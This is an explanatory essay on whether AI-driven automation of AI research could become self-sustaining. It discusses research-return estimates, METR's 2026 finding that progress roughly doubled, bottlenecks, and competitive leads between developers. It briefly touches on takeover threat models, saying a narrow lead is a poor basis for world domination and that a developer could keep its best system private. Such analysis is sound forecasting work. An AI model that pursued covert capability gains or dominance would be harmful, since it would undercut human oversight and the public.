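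An algorithm is more efficient if it needs less computing power to train a model of the same ability. Efficiency has been tripling every year or so, while the effort developers put into research has also roughly tripled. Tripling efficiency again in the same time therefore seems to take three times the effort, and the return to research is about 1.

Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If each point made research 15 percent more productive, seven points would make it nearly three times as productive. The AI would then supply almost all the extra effort needed for the next tripling, and any larger gain per point would make progress speed up by itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain has been about 9 percent per point since the launch of coding agents, programs that write and test software with little supervision.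 At that rate, seven points make research less than twice as productive, so the acceleration would fade unless developers kept adding people and chips.

The gap between 9 and 15 percent is not very reassuring. The economists think the 9 percent has been rising, and they derived it from reports of how much AI helps engineers, which vary a lot. Technical workers in one survey said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic reported roughly fourfold gains with Claude Mythos Preview. The 15 percent threshold is uncertain too. The paper cites another estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year, which would lower the threshold to about 7 percent, below the current feedback of 9 percent.

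Writing for METR (2026), a research organization that measures AI capabilities, two of the economists said their calibration was very loose and meant as a first draft. They could not rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

An acceleration could also stop early. Suppose training a model involves two steps that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step 100 times more efficient would cut the total by just under half, and improving it further would save almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow abilities, such as making code run faster, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. AI might improve quickly at tasks with answers that a computer can check, but much more slowly at negotiation or running a factory. Such a lead would be valuable to a software company but a poor basis for world domination.

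### The evidence from late 2026

In November 2026 METR published an assessment based partly on Anthropic's internal evidence. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up, and attributed most of the increase to AI doing research. *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) reports that METR attributed almost all of it to AI. Anthropic redacted some of the evidence, so outsiders cannot fully check how much AI contributed.

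Linch argues that if overall progress doubles, research must have sped up by much more, because AI assistance does not directly give a developer more chips or data. For example, if half of all progress came from research and half from additional computing power, research would have to become three times as fast to double the total.

This is stronger evidence than the engineers' estimates, because it concerns the models that came out of the research. It conflicts with the more cautious view in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, which argues that progress will be closer to linear because adding more AI agents to a problem brings more repetition and waste. Such losses may well grow later, but the doubling of the pace suggests that they had not yet canceled the gains.

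But a doubling does not prove that progress has become self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that progress can be rapid without being self-sustaining, for instance when spending rises quickly. It can also become self-sustaining before anyone sees an acceleration. The difference depends on whether one improvement leads to a larger or smaller one in the next round of development, and a single change in speed can't show which.

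Even if research alone is not enough, economic growth could strengthen the feedback by paying for more research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model this effect in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their simulation, fully automating software research and 5 percent of the research in other fields leads to growth without limit within six years. Full automation is a demanding condition, and Sarma and colleagues reported in October 2026 that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda.

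Who stays ahead depends less on the size of the speed-up than on who gets it. Positive technology feedback in Sytsma's model means that the leader gains on its rivals. METR assessed only one developer, so its assessment can't show whether that is happening, and OpenAI and Google also use AI in their research. Suppose Anthropic's best model is 4 points ahead on the Epoch index and everyone is improving by 14 points a year. Anthropic is then about three and a half months ahead. If everyone's pace doubles and the gap stays at 4 points, the lead shrinks to less than two months.

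So far, the developer with the best released model keeps changing, which fits developers speeding up together better than one pulling away from the rest. But a developer that kept its best research system private could pull away for months before public rankings showed it.
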